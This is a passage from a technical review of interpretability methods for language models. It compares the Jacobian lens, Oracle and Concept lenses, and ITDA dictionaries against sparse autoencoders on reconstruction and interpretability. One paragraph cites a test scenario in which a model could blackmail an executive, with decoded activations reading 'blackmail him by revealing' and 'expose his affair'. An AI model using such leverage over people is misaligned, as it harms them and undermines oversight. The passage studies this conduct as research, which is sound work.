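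In the naming test, however, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all the edits to the same length, so the 59% and 5% don't measure the effects of the two parts at their natural sizes. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length, so rescaling enlarges it nearly four times as much as it enlarges the rest.

Standard measures of a dictionary could easily miss this kind of importance. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version of the experiment, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to near zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text also changed little. Cross-entropy loss averages over such text, so it would give little weight to the cases where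 the J-space matters most.

### Why variance is a poor guide

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why J-lens vectors need not account for much variance. For a direction v of length one, they write the strength of the averaged Jacobian as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a(v), is the average size of the network's response to a small step along v. The second is the share of that response that remains after averaging over later tokens, and the third, ρ_c(v), is the share of the result that remains after averaging over contexts. The direction that raised the score of "spider" by 3 in half the contexts and lowered it by 3 in the rest has a large a(v) but a ρ_c(v) of zero.

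None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and later layers respond only to the second, all J-lens vectors point along the second axis, which holds about 1% of the variance. If the standard deviations were swapped, that axis would hold about 99%. Ostrow and colleagues prove that, in general, the directions the averaging favours may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The low figures for Claude are therefore compatible with causal importance but are not evidence for it.

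The same analysis shows why J-lens vectors overlap. Each one is a mixture of input directions, weighted by how strongly J responds to each direction and how well the resulting output matches the token. If a few directions dominate J, they also dominate most of the token vectors, which raises the dictionary's coherence. The overlap is most severe in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the vectors crowded into a small part of the space.

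Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate the lens to linear regression. Let y be the average final residual stream over the current and later tokens. If activations had a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal

J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h. In that case, fitting a linear map to the data would give the same lens as averaging derivatives, and avoiding training would make no difference to the result. But activations are far from Gaussian, as Ostrow and colleagues object, partly because of massive activations. Yan and colleagues themselves derive the size of the gap, which depends on how the output varies with the non-Gaussian part of the distribution.

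They also found that a small share of token pairs dominates the average. Some of these pairs link a token to itself or to a near neighbour, and others involve a few tokens that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Using only the 10 to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts, so the plain average over all pairs is convenient but apparently not the best choice.

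### Uninformative layers and missing words

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the lens's top tokens are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. Yan and colleagues give some support for the second explanation. They found that on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the errors of the linear approximation were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output. A variant called the R-lens changes how the backward pass assigns influence to earlier layers, and its developers report that it reads early layers more faithfully. In the last few layers, the lens works but mainly shows the next token, which the model's output already reveals.

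The vocabulary is a more basic limit. The concept "blackmail" may appear in an activation's code only as "black", which is also the first piece of "black hole". Concepts with no short name may not appear at all. A human-chosen concept list can have missing entries too, but here the gaps come from the tokeniser.

It may also explain some of the failed swaps. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals or numbers in questions about them, the new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. In most failures, the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. The model may represent small integers in directions that don't match their tokens, or it may do arithmetic on them without using the J-space.

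One invited review of the work, also published by Anthropic, accepted the main finding that models store intermediate concepts along consistent directions, but treated each J-lens vector as a noisy approximation to such a direction. On this view, the lens is more useful for generating hypotheses about what a model is computing than for confirming them. An edit is riskier than a reading because adding a J-lens vector to an activation also adds its error. The results with pure J-lens vectors suggest that this error is often tolerable for familiar concepts, but a failed edit is hard to interpret.

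### Which concept fills which role

A J-space code lists tokens with coefficients and has no obvious place to record who did what. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor", for example, contain the same concepts. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-space codes can record this difference, and *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three open models.

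They decomposed each activation into 16 J-lens vectors with nonnegative OMP, then trained a linear classifier on the rebuilt activation to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted upon. For comparison, they trained the same classifier on the full activation, on the remainder, and on the activation's projection onto 16 random dimensions. The table shows accuracy at the last token of the sentence. Guessing would score 0.50.

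| Classifier's input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 16 random dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

A code that discards most of the activation will lose information, so the random dimensions are the fairer comparison. The J-space component scores slightly below them on every model, so the J-lens vectors do not specifically capture role information. More flexible classifiers did not change this result.

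The classifier scored nearly perfectly on the full activation for the pair of people it had seen in training, such as doctor and nurse. When Dawlah and colleagues tested it on a new pair, its accuracy fell to 0.283, well below chance. It had therefore not learned a general direction for "the one acting", and the experiment doesn't settle how the models represent roles.

Removing J-space directions gave a less uniform result. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active directions at the person's token lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Accuracy on questions about which person matched a professional description stayed at 0.920, and removing random directions did little harm. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage. On Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell on the other questions as well as on those about roles. At least one model seems to use these directions to determine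 roles, even though the classifiers could not recover the roles from the J-space component.

Dawlah and colleagues also tried and failed to change the roles by steering. This is weak evidence because their check of the editing method failed too. Swapping one person's J-lens vector for another's, the kind of edit that worked on Claude, barely changed the outputs of any of the three models. Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues edited a band of layers, which may explain the difference.

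### From tokens to phrases

Gurnee and colleagues offer two ways around the single-token limit. The first, the Template Lens, is a dictionary of class means for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes short passages that would naturally continue with it. To compute the word's atom, they take the average activation at the end of these passages and subtract the mean for all other words. They then multiply the difference by the inverse covariance matrix of the activations, which reduces the weight of directions in which activations always vary widely.

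On two-step questions, the Template Lens found intermediate concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. However, the Template Lens needs a few hundred forward passes for each word, and someone has to supply the list of words. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early.

The Oracle Lens removes the need for a list by training two more models. The first, a reconstructor, learns to turn any phrase into a vector like those of the Template Lens. Reinforcement learning then trains the second, the oracle, to propose phrases whose vectors reconstruct the activation well, while the reconstructor stays frozen. To decode an activation, the oracle proposes phrases (ten, for example), the reconstructor turns them into vectors, and nonnegative least squares finds the coefficients.

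Oracle Lens codes are easier to read than J-lens codes. In a test scenario where a model could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed only "black", while the Oracle Lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and". On Haiku 4.5, the phrases explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% for J-lens vectors, because it applies after whitening, which rescales activations so that every direction has equal variance. The Oracle Lens still ends with a nonnegative sum of a few vectors, but it is no longer training-free, because one trained model produces the vectors and another selects which ones to try.

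*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, an alternative that requires less compute. It takes high-ranking tokens as possible beginnings of a concept and has the model complete them, so "black" might become "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt, derives a vector from the activations that follow, and compares this vector with the original activation.

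Across 2,400 questions and five open models, Concept Lens placed the right concept in its top ten in 36.6% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for the Template Lens. Starting from the R-lens instead of the J-lens raised this to 54.5%. The main difficulty was getting the right concept into the list of candidates. When Gong and colleagues added it by hand, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases on every model. Concept Lens ranks each candidate separately and doesn't rebuild the activation from them, so near-synonyms can fill its list as they fill a list of top inner products.

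## Reconstruction compared with trained sparse autoencoders

Two published studies compare ITDA's reconstructions with those of trained SAEs, with opposite results. On small language models, ITDA did better than older types of SAE but worse than newer ones, and on Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than trained SAEs. On the image generator FLUX.1, it generally did better than they did. There appear to be no later comparisons on newer language models.

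### ITDA on three language models

Leask and colleagues built ITDA dictionaries for the residual streams of Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They used passages from the Pile, a large public text dataset, cut to 128 tokens each. The cross-entropy loss scores come from *SAEBench*.

The two methods are hard to match exactly. A ReLU SAE has a fixed number of latents, but its L0 varies between activations. ITDA limits L0 but not dictionary size, so Leask and colleagues cropped its dictionaries to a fixed size. Cropping puts ITDA at some disadvantage because it discards atoms that had passed the threshold.

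On the Pythia models, ITDA generally scored higher than ReLU SAEs and lower than TopK SAEs. In a separate comparison by Choi and colleagues on Pythia-160M, with 3,072 atoms and an L0 of about 32, ReLU SAEs explained 84% of the variance and TopK SAEs explained 90%. That comparison used different SAEs and a different measure, but if the gap were similar here, ITDA would be within a few percentage points of both types.

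On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA did substantially worse than the pretrained SAEs. Leask and colleagues don't explain why. The pretrained SAEs for Gemma may have been better than those for Pythia. Gemma's residual stream also has 2,304 dimensions, compared with 512 and 768 for the Pythia models, so a dictionary of the same size has fewer entries per dimension. Another possible reason is ITDA's lack of an offset, which would be easy to test by subtracting the mean activation first.

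Leask and colleagues give no reconstruction scores for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, the two largest models for which they built dictionaries. They considered *SAEBench* infeasible at that size because collecting the activations takes too much compute. But they could have calculated the fraction of variance unexplained for the 70B dictionary with little extra compute, because they used it to decode activations from 10,000 prompts, and matching pursuit computes the remainder of every activation it decodes.

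### Tokens and dictionary size

ITDA used 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs were trained on hundreds of millions. Leask and colleagues report that this was enough for ITDA to reach its maximum performance. ITDA should plateau early when its dictionary has a fixed final size, because it never changes an atom. Once it has enough atoms, more data can help only by changing which ones are kept when the dictionary is cropped. An SAE can keep improving because it adjusts its atoms with every batch.

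The SAEs received hundreds of millions of tokens but may have needed fewer. Leask and colleagues also tested both methods on Pythia-70M with a limited number of tokens. They didn't crop the ITDA dictionaries here, because small samples yielded too few atoms to reach the usual size. The ITDA dictionary therefore grows with the number of tokens, while the SAE stays the same size. Isolating the effect of the data would require giving each SAE as many latents as there are atoms in the ITDA dictionary built from the same tokens.

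Some methods that train their atoms also need little data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents BeFOND, which learns a dictionary but finds each code by iterative search instead of an encoder. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 524,000 atoms, BeFOND needed about 6 million tokens to match the sparse-probing accuracy of public SAEs trained on 8 billion. DB-KSVD, which also has no encoder, fitted its atoms to only 2.6 million activations.

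A synthetic experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues shows the same pattern. Their method alternates FISTA with updates to the atoms. On activations made from 100 features, the correlation between its estimated coefficients and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 by 1,000 samples. SAEs did not match the method with any amount of data. Dropping the encoder may therefore do more to reduce the number of tokens ITDA needs than leaving the atoms untrained does.

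Leask and colleagues also suggest using the savings to build much larger ITDA dictionaries, which could match the reconstructions of smaller SAEs. This could work, but the dictionaries being compared would no longer be equal in size, and every extra atom adds computation to decoding.

### The opposite result on FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues used FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of the model that can generate images in one step. They worked mainly on layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters, with 256 by 256 pixel images. Across several values of L0 and dictionary size, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs of similar size.

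The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result:

| | Language models (Leask and colleagues) | FLUX.1 (Shabalin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to ITDA | Activations as recorded | Activations centred and rescaled |
| SAEs | Several types, including ReLU and TopK | TopK, trained on whitened activations |
| Training tokens for SAEs | Hundreds of millions | 30 million |
| Measure | Cross-entropy loss score | Squared correlation |
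| ITDA's result | Above ReLU and below TopK on Pythia, far behind on Gemma | Generally ahead |

Most of the variance in FLUX.1's activations lies in a few dozen directions. Shabalin and colleagues first trained SAEs on these activations without normalising them. The SAEs explained over 60% of the variance, but more than 99% of their latents were dead, leaving fewer than 1,000 in use. With normalisation, the share of dead latents fell below 30%.

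Even so, an SAE with 64,000 latents might have used only about 45,000 of them. Every ITDA atom can reconstruct the activation it came from, although matching pursuit may never select some atoms on new data. A comparison at equal nominal size therefore probably favours ITDA slightly. But reconstruction usually improves slowly with dictionary size, so having up to 30% of the latents unused seems too little to explain the whole result.

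The SAEs were trained on whitened activations, which are rotated onto their principal components and rescaled so that every component has the same variance. This changes which errors training penalises most. Suppose one component originally has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. Reconstruction A leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in both, while B leaves 5% in the first and 60% in the second. After whitening, A has the lower average unexplained fraction, 0.20 against 0.325, so training favours A. In the original space, B is better, with an FVU of 0.055 against 0.20.

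Shabalin and colleagues centred and rescaled the activations for ITDA but did not apply the rotation they used for the SAEs. The two methods therefore had different reconstruction targets. However, in other experiments the SAEs performed about as well without the rotation, so whitening is unlikely to be the main reason the two methods' results differ.

Shabalin and colleagues call their measure "variance explained", but their formula is the squared correlation between each coordinate of the activations and the same coordinate of the reconstructions, combined over all coordinates. This differs from one minus the FVU. If the activations have a mean of zero and every reconstruction is exactly half its activation, the squared correlation is 1 while the FVU is 0.25. Adding the same constant error to every reconstruction doesn't change the correlation either.

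An SAE learns to avoid both kinds of error because they raise its training loss. ITDA has no training step, so a measure that ignores these errors may favour it. The measure also weights every coordinate equally, much like the rescaling applied to ITDA's inputs. Shabalin and colleagues also calculated FVU for both methods at several layers, but their statement that ITDA is generally better refers to the tests on layer 18.

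The FLUX.1 SAEs were trained on 30 million tokens, while *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs on about 17 billion tokens from DINOv2, a vision model. The FLUX.1 SAEs would probably have improved with more training, and their short training may be the simplest explanation for the result. If so, ITDA is a good choice when there isn't enough compute to train an SAE properly.

**Centring.** Only Shabalin and colleagues subtracted the mean before building the ITDA dictionary. If this explains the difference, the original ITDA has an easily fixed flaw, and subtracting the mean would also raise its scores on language models.

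Shabalin and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them. The comparison also measures only how closely the reconstructions match the activations. Comparing the images that FLUX.1 generates from ITDA and SAE reconstructions would be a counterpart to the cross-entropy loss score.

### The dictionary and the solver

Even with better-trained SAEs, neither study's comparison would separate the effect of ITDA's atoms from the effect of its solver, because ITDA differs from an SAE in both.

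Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.20 and ITDA has 0.21. If matching pursuit on the SAE's own dictionary gives 0.14, the search lowers the FVU by 0.06, and replacing the trained atoms with stored activations raises it by 0.07. ITDA's dictionary would then be much worse than the SAE's, even though the two methods have almost the same FVU. If matching pursuit on the SAE's dictionary gives 0.20 instead, the stored activations are almost as good as the trained atoms. The published comparisons can't distinguish between these cases.

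Separating the two effects takes four measurements on the same activations:

| | One-pass encoder | Matching pursuit or a similar search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained atoms | Ordinary SAE: measured in both studies | SAE decoder with a new search, or an SAE trained with matching pursuit: measured, but not alongside ITDA |
| Stored activations | Encoder trained for fixed atoms: apparently never measured | ITDA: measured in both studies |

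One could fill the empty cell by using a frozen ITDA dictionary as the decoder of an SAE and training only the encoder. The result would no longer be training-free, but it would show how much reconstruction from stored activations depends on a good search. It may depend on search more than reconstruction from trained atoms does, because stored activations overlap more and a one-pass encoder handles overlap badly. In that case, the effects of the dictionary and the solver wouldn't add up, and the other three cells wouldn't be enough to predict this one.

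All four cells would need the same L0, dictionary size, centring and rule on negative coefficients. ITDA allows negative coefficients and SAEs usually don't. A dictionary of 4,000 atoms with signed coefficients can produce the same reconstructions as a dictionary of 8,000 atoms, the originals and their negatives, with nonnegative coefficients, so this difference alone could explain part of any advantage for ITDA.

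### Matching pursuit with trained atoms

The upper right cell has the most evidence. Earlier experiments that replaced the encoder of a finished SAE usually found better reconstructions at the same L0. Another way to fill the cell is to use matching pursuit throughout training, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* does with its MP-SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, describes an MP-SAE as a TopK SAE that selects its latents one after another instead of all at once. For each activation:

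1. The encoder runs matching pursuit for a set number of steps, using the decoder's own atoms.
2. The squared length of the final remainder is the loss.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the atoms to lower that loss.

The atoms therefore adapt to the solver, which they can't do in ITDA or when researchers replace the encoder after training.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, compared MP-SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, the MP-SAE reconstructed the images better at every L0, despite having half as many parameters because it needs no separate encoder. With L0 fixed at 10, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other SAEs levelled off. This gives some support for building larger ITDA dictionaries, since matching pursuit seems able to use atoms that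 a one-pass encoder cannot. But the atoms were trained, and the inputs were small images rather than activations.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* found the same advantage on activations from four vision models. At similar L0, MP-SAEs consistently explained more of the variance than other SAEs. Their dictionaries also had higher cumulative coherence, but the atoms that appeared together in a code overlapped less than those in other SAEs' codes. So the heavy overlap among stored activations does not necessarily lead to poor reconstructions.

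In a small language experiment in the same paper, matching pursuit needed good atoms to make use of extra steps. The experiment used a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories, and SAEs trained at an L0 of 100. As the code grew beyond 100 atoms, the finished MP-SAE's error kept falling, while the TopK SAE's error rose sharply. With the same solver but dictionaries from early in the MP-SAE's training, the error levelled off.

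MP-SAEs also reconstruct the activations of larger language models well. On Pythia-160M, with 6,144 atoms and an L0 of 64, Choi and colleagues' MP-SAEs explained 97% of the variance, compared with 93% for Matryoshka SAEs. They did so even though 2,273 of their atoms counted as duplicates.

The most useful results for judging ITDA compare MP-SAEs with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The MP-SAEs were trained with the open-source library SAELens on 300 million tokens from the Pile, and had about 32,000 latents. The other SAEs were the same size and were trained on the same data. At L0 values of about 85 and 265, the MP-SAEs explained more of the variance than either of the other two types.

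ITDA did substantially worse than SAEs on this same model, also with a matching pursuit solver. The baselines and measures differed, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared. But matching pursuit improves reconstruction with trained atoms, so it is unlikely to be the reason for ITDA's poor result. The more likely cause is the stored activations, including the mean component they all share. Like ITDA, the MP-SAE in *SynthSAEBench* has no offset, but training can turn one of its atoms into the mean. ITDA can't do this because each of its atoms is a single activation.

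The Gemma MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better but did worse on two other measures. On more than 140 sparse-probing datasets, they scored below both other types, whether the classifier used one latent or 16. They also showed more feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken over its role. However, *From Flat to Hierarchical* had found that MP-SAEs avoided absorption on a synthetic hierarchy of 20 concepts, while ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did not. Vafaii and colleagues describe the results of iterative search on language models as mixed.

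One possible explanation is that, with the more flexible solver, training learns atoms that combine features. If "animal" and "dog" occur together on some tokens, an atom that combines them lets the code use one fewer atom and lowers the error, but it makes "animal" harder to detect. ITDA has no training step that could produce such combinations, but its atoms are whole activations, which already combine many features.

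No one appears to have tested trained atoms with a search on FLUX.1, so ITDA's lead there could come entirely from its solver. Running gradient pursuit on the decoders of the SAEs that Shabalin and colleagues have already trained would test this directly. If the SAEs' atoms then matched or beat ITDA, the lead would come from the search. If ITDA stayed ahead, its stored activations would be better atoms than those the SAEs learned from 30 million tokens, and training the SAEs for longer could show whether that advantage lasts.

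## How interpretable the atoms and codes are

A low reconstruction error doesn't show what a code means. Researchers interpret an SAE latent by collecting passages on which it is active and working out what they have in common. A stored activation is labeled from the start with the prompt and token that produced it. This label only records where the activation came from, whereas people choose a concept vector's name in advance to describe a meaning.

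### Three atoms from Llama 3.1 70B

Leask and colleagues checked such labels on their dictionary of 17,939 atoms for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. They decoded 10,000 prompts from the Pile, about 1.28 million tokens, and for each of three atoms looked at passages where it was active. They say they cherry-picked the atoms, so the results don't show how a typical atom behaves. They drew the passages at random within bands of coefficient size, which makes the passages a fairer sample.

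The label of atom 50 is the word "How" at the start of an article about a television detective. The atom is active on "How" in questions about programming and trigonometry, so the token describes it well and the rest of the prompt doesn't matter.

Atom 16990 comes from the word "surprising" in a flattering blog comment. Its coefficient is above 2 in five passages of the sample. Three of them express surprise, with the words "astounds" (5.48), "Surprising" (3.93) and "Unbelievable" (2.17). The other two contain "It's great that" (3.78) and "It is much easier to" (2.14). The atom's source sentence begins "It's surprising", so the atom may combine surprise with the use of "It is" and an adjective to pass judgement.

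Atom 17002 comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help. Leask and colleagues use it as an example of a misleading label, since the atom is mostly active on offers of help, especially to students. Whether the token or its context matters is not clear from the label, and is not fully clear from the sampled passages either. Of the five passages with a coefficient above 2, one comes from another study service and one from an offer to help businesses, but one is a code comment that starts a list with "a)".

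The remaining two passages come from the same homework advertisement as the atom. The "much easier" passage for atom 16990 also comes from the blog comment that supplied that atom. An atom is often active near its own source, whatever it represents elsewhere, so these passages are not evidence that a label generalises. Leaving out each atom's source document would have made the test stricter.

### One code in full

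The labels of the atoms in a code also have to make sense together. The code for the camera patent, used earlier as an example of overlapping atoms, decomposes the activation at the last token of a passage that ends "by obtaining information on". The table shows some of the code's atoms. The last column is a guess based on the labels and is not part of the code.

| Coefficient | Where the atom comes from | What it may share with the camera passage |
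|---|---|---|
| 4.22 | A text on electronic imaging for processing cheques | The topic of imaging, or the style of a patent |
| 2.76 | A patent about a conductive part inside an insulator | The style of a patent |
| 2.53 | A text on a touch-screen terminal that scans frequencies | Devices that exchange signals |
| 2.02 | A pregnancy diary, with "as much information on" | The words "information on" |
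| 1.19 | A text on how gait changes with age | Unclear |
| 1.16 | A question in Portuguese about saving a username | Unclear, perhaps handling data |
| 1.02 | Software documentation, with "For more information see" | The word "information" |
| 0.64 | A text on the motions of the Moon | Unclear |

The pregnancy diary in this list shares wording with the patent, so the atom probably has nothing to do with pregnancy here. Comparing the exact words around each token would therefore work better than summarising the code by the topics of its source texts, which would give the wrong interpretation.

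Several atoms that point to the same thing are more informative than any single label. For example, the atoms from the insulator patent probably reflect the style of a patent. It's harder to tell whether the code also reflects cameras. The strongest atom, on electronic imaging, is close to that topic, but its text also reads like a patent, so matching pursuit could have selected it for either reason.

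The coefficients give a rough idea of where to stop reading. Leask and colleagues list 23 atoms for this code. If plain matching pursuit picked each atom once, the square of a coefficient is the amount by which that atom reduced the squared length of the remainder. The strongest five atoms would then account for 71% of the total reduction from these 23, and the weakest eleven for 11%. The weakest eleven coefficients also fall only from 0.87 to 0.64, as one might expect when the search is fitting the remainder with whatever atoms happen to overlap with it. The random-direction control that Gurnee and colleagues used for J-lens vectors would show more precisely where the useful part of the code ends.

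Another published code, for the end of a medical abstract ("represent a rare clinical"), is easier to read. The strongest atom (5.07) comes from a report of "two clinical cases" of dental surgery, and others come from "Clinical comparison" (3.07) and "clinical remission" (1.97). Two more seem to match "rare" instead, one from a passage about a "relatively frequent side effect" (2.27) and one from a programmer's remark about "a strange thing" in Python (1.30). Together, the labels suggest both "rare" and "clinical", although no single atom stands for "rare". The code also includes an atom from a text about a LEGO set (0.85), for no obvious reason.

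### Similar in what respect?

The main objection to these codes is that, because stored activations mix features, a code can show which prompts an activation resembles without showing in what respect it resembles them. Psychologists have long known this problem from studies of human judgement. *Cognitive residues of similarity* (O'Toole and Keane, 2013) traces it to a 1993 paper by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, which argued that anyone asking whether two things are similar must also ask "similar with respect to what?" Two objects may look alike, serve the same purpose or belong in the same kitchen.

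Computer vision has the same difficulty with classifiers that explain a decision by showing a similar training image, called a prototype. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) gives an example of two image patches that people would expect to be dissimilar, but that the classifier treats as similar because of their texture. The paper addresses this by measuring how much hue, shape, texture, contrast and saturation each contribute to the similarity.

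The French contract atom from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), shows how the problem affects codes. Its inner product is 1.4 with another French contract, (1, 1), 0.8 with an English contract, (0, 1), and 0.6 with a French recipe, (1, 0). If no other atom fits better, matching pursuit will use this atom for all three. A coefficient of 0.8 could then come from legal text that isn't French, and a coefficient of 0.6 from French text that isn't legal.

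The usual reply is that the label is only a starting point. As with an SAE latent, researchers can name an atom after what the passages that activate it most have in common. This works for atom 17002, where the passages point to offers of help although the label doesn't. SAE latents can also mix features, so the two methods differ in degree. But SAE training can separate features that occur in different combinations, whereas ITDA stores each mixture without separating it.

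The reply is also weaker for small coefficients. In the calculation above, the top-activating examples would all be French contracts, so a researcher would reasonably name the atom "French contract", which would be half wrong for both the English contract and the French recipe. This could be one reason Leask and colleagues found small coefficients hard to interpret, though they note that small values are hard to interpret in SAEs too.

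Barin-Pacela and colleagues designed their synthetic tests around a version of this problem. Suppose feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in the training data. A classifier for feature 1 can then score well by detecting feature 2, and the mistake shows only when feature 1 occurs with feature 3 instead. The passage offering help to businesses informally tests atom 17002 in this way. It keeps the offer of help but removes the homework, and the atom's coefficient was still 2.13. A systematic test would need many such passages, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language.

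One could test what an atom in a single code represents by editing the text and decomposing it again. Replacing "camera" with "pump" in the patent passage would show whether the imaging atom depends on the topic. If its coefficient stayed near 4.22, the atom would mainly reflect patent style. Describing the camera system in a newspaper article would test whether the atom mainly reflects the topic instead. Each edit requires only one more run of the model and one more search.

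### Negative coefficients

Leask and colleagues' published lists leave out coefficients below 0.0001, including all negative ones. The list for the camera passage has 23 atoms, although the search took 40 steps. The smallest coefficient listed is 0.637, so almost all of the other 17 steps must have picked atoms with negative coefficients or picked the same atoms again. A large part of the code may therefore be missing from the list.

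A negative coefficient can cancel part of another atom rather than indicate the opposite of its own atom's meaning. Suppose the dictionary contains only the atoms "French contract", (0.6, 0.8), and "French", (1, 0), and the activation comes from an English contract, (0, 1). Orthogonal matching pursuit returns 1.25 × "French contract" − 0.75 × "French", which rebuilds the activation exactly. The −0.75 removes the French part of "French contract", so it makes sense only when read together with that atom.

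The figure of 0.000743% for large negative coefficients is hard to interpret without knowing what Leask and colleagues counted. If they counted all 17,939 coefficients for each token, including zeros, about 170,000 were large and negative, or one for every seven or eight tokens. If they counted only the nonzero coefficients, of which each token has at most 40, fewer than 400 in the whole sample were large and negative. The examples for atom 50 slightly favour the first reading, since at least five passages gave that atom alone a coefficient below −2. Two of these passages, one about a detox programme (−3.62) and one about free shipping (−2.90), have no obvious connection with the word "How" or its opposite.

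### Scores on *SAEBench*

Leask and colleagues also ran two interpretability tests from *SAEBench* on the three smaller language models from their reconstruction comparison. They describe ITDA's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs. But in their conclusion, they say ITDA's main limitation is that it performs worse than recent SAEs, such as TopK, on reconstruction and interpretability tasks, though it often does about as well as ReLU SAEs.

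They advise "strong caution" with these results because the benchmark's designers had SAEs in mind. They left out two other *SAEBench* tests because these rely on properties of an SAE's decoder that an ITDA dictionary lacks. They kept sparse probing but warn that its way of selecting latents is not comparable between the two methods.

Negative coefficients cause part of the difficulty, because sparse probing selects latents by how much their average coefficients differ between classes. Suppose an atom has a coefficient of 2 on half of the French texts, −2 on the other half and 0 on texts in other languages. The coefficient's absolute value would identify every French text, but its average is zero on both French and other texts, so the procedure would not select the atom. Scaling causes the rest. Halving an atom's length and doubling its coefficients leaves the reconstructions unchanged but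 doubles the difference in averages, so the selection depends partly on how each method scales its atoms.

Automated interpretability applies more directly, because it needs only a description of an atom and a record of where the atom is active. But the tester still has to decide whether a negative coefficient counts as active. If it does, the passages about the detox programme and the free shipping offer would count as activating atom 50, and a description based on the word "How" would not fit them.

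Independent component analysis is a classical method that, like ITDA, takes little compute. It looks for directions whose strengths vary as independently of one another as possible. *ICA Lens* (2026) reports that it also gets results competitive with those of public SAEs, from a much smaller set of directions. The method fits those directions to the data, so it is not training-free.

### Colours and objects on FLUX.1

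Shabalin and colleagues adapted automated interpretability to images. They compared ITDA and SAEs on layer 18 of FLUX.1, at an L0 of 64 and with 64,000 atoms. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was given the images on which an atom was most active, with the active areas painted blue, and described what they had in common. The same model then judged single images against that description. ITDA atoms and SAE latents scored about equally well. Both generally scored higher than the network's own neurons, although a few neurons had extremely high scores.

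On manual inspection, ITDA atoms typically captured general attributes such as colours, textures and regions of the image, while SAE latents captured more concrete objects, such as hats and faces. SAE latents also covered more of the relevant pixels, whereas ITDA atoms were active on scattered patches. The scores did not reflect this difference. Shabalin and colleagues illustrate it with five examples of each kind, so its size is uncertain.

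The way ITDA builds its dictionary may explain this. Each ITDA atom is the activation of a single image patch, so an atom from a red hat contains the patch's colour and texture as well as whatever represents the hat. New patches may then match it mainly by colour. An SAE latent can instead adjust to thousands of patches from hats of different colours, which would average out the colour. A simple test of this hypothesis would be to average stored activations from the same kind of object.

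Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may favour simple characteristics such as colour. The judge is told to check whether a description fits the highlighted area in images on which the atom was most active. A description such as "bright red areas" could therefore score well even if the atom is inactive on most red areas in other images. The scores also don't show whether the network uses an atom. Shabalin and colleagues tested this for SAE latents by adding them to the network's activations, and the generated images often changed as expected, but they report no such test for ITDA atoms.

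### What a high score can prove

Even a score free of these problems would not show that the atoms match what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each token received a new random input vector every time it appeared.

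The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models such as Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B. ITDA's language-model scores come from small models, so they may be somewhat more informative than scores from larger models.

In another control, from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, Gemma-2-2B, but fixed the SAE's decoder at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In sparse probing at an L0 of 225, the best single latent for each concept averaged 0.70 accuracy, the same as with a fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the same could happen with tens of thousands of stored activations.

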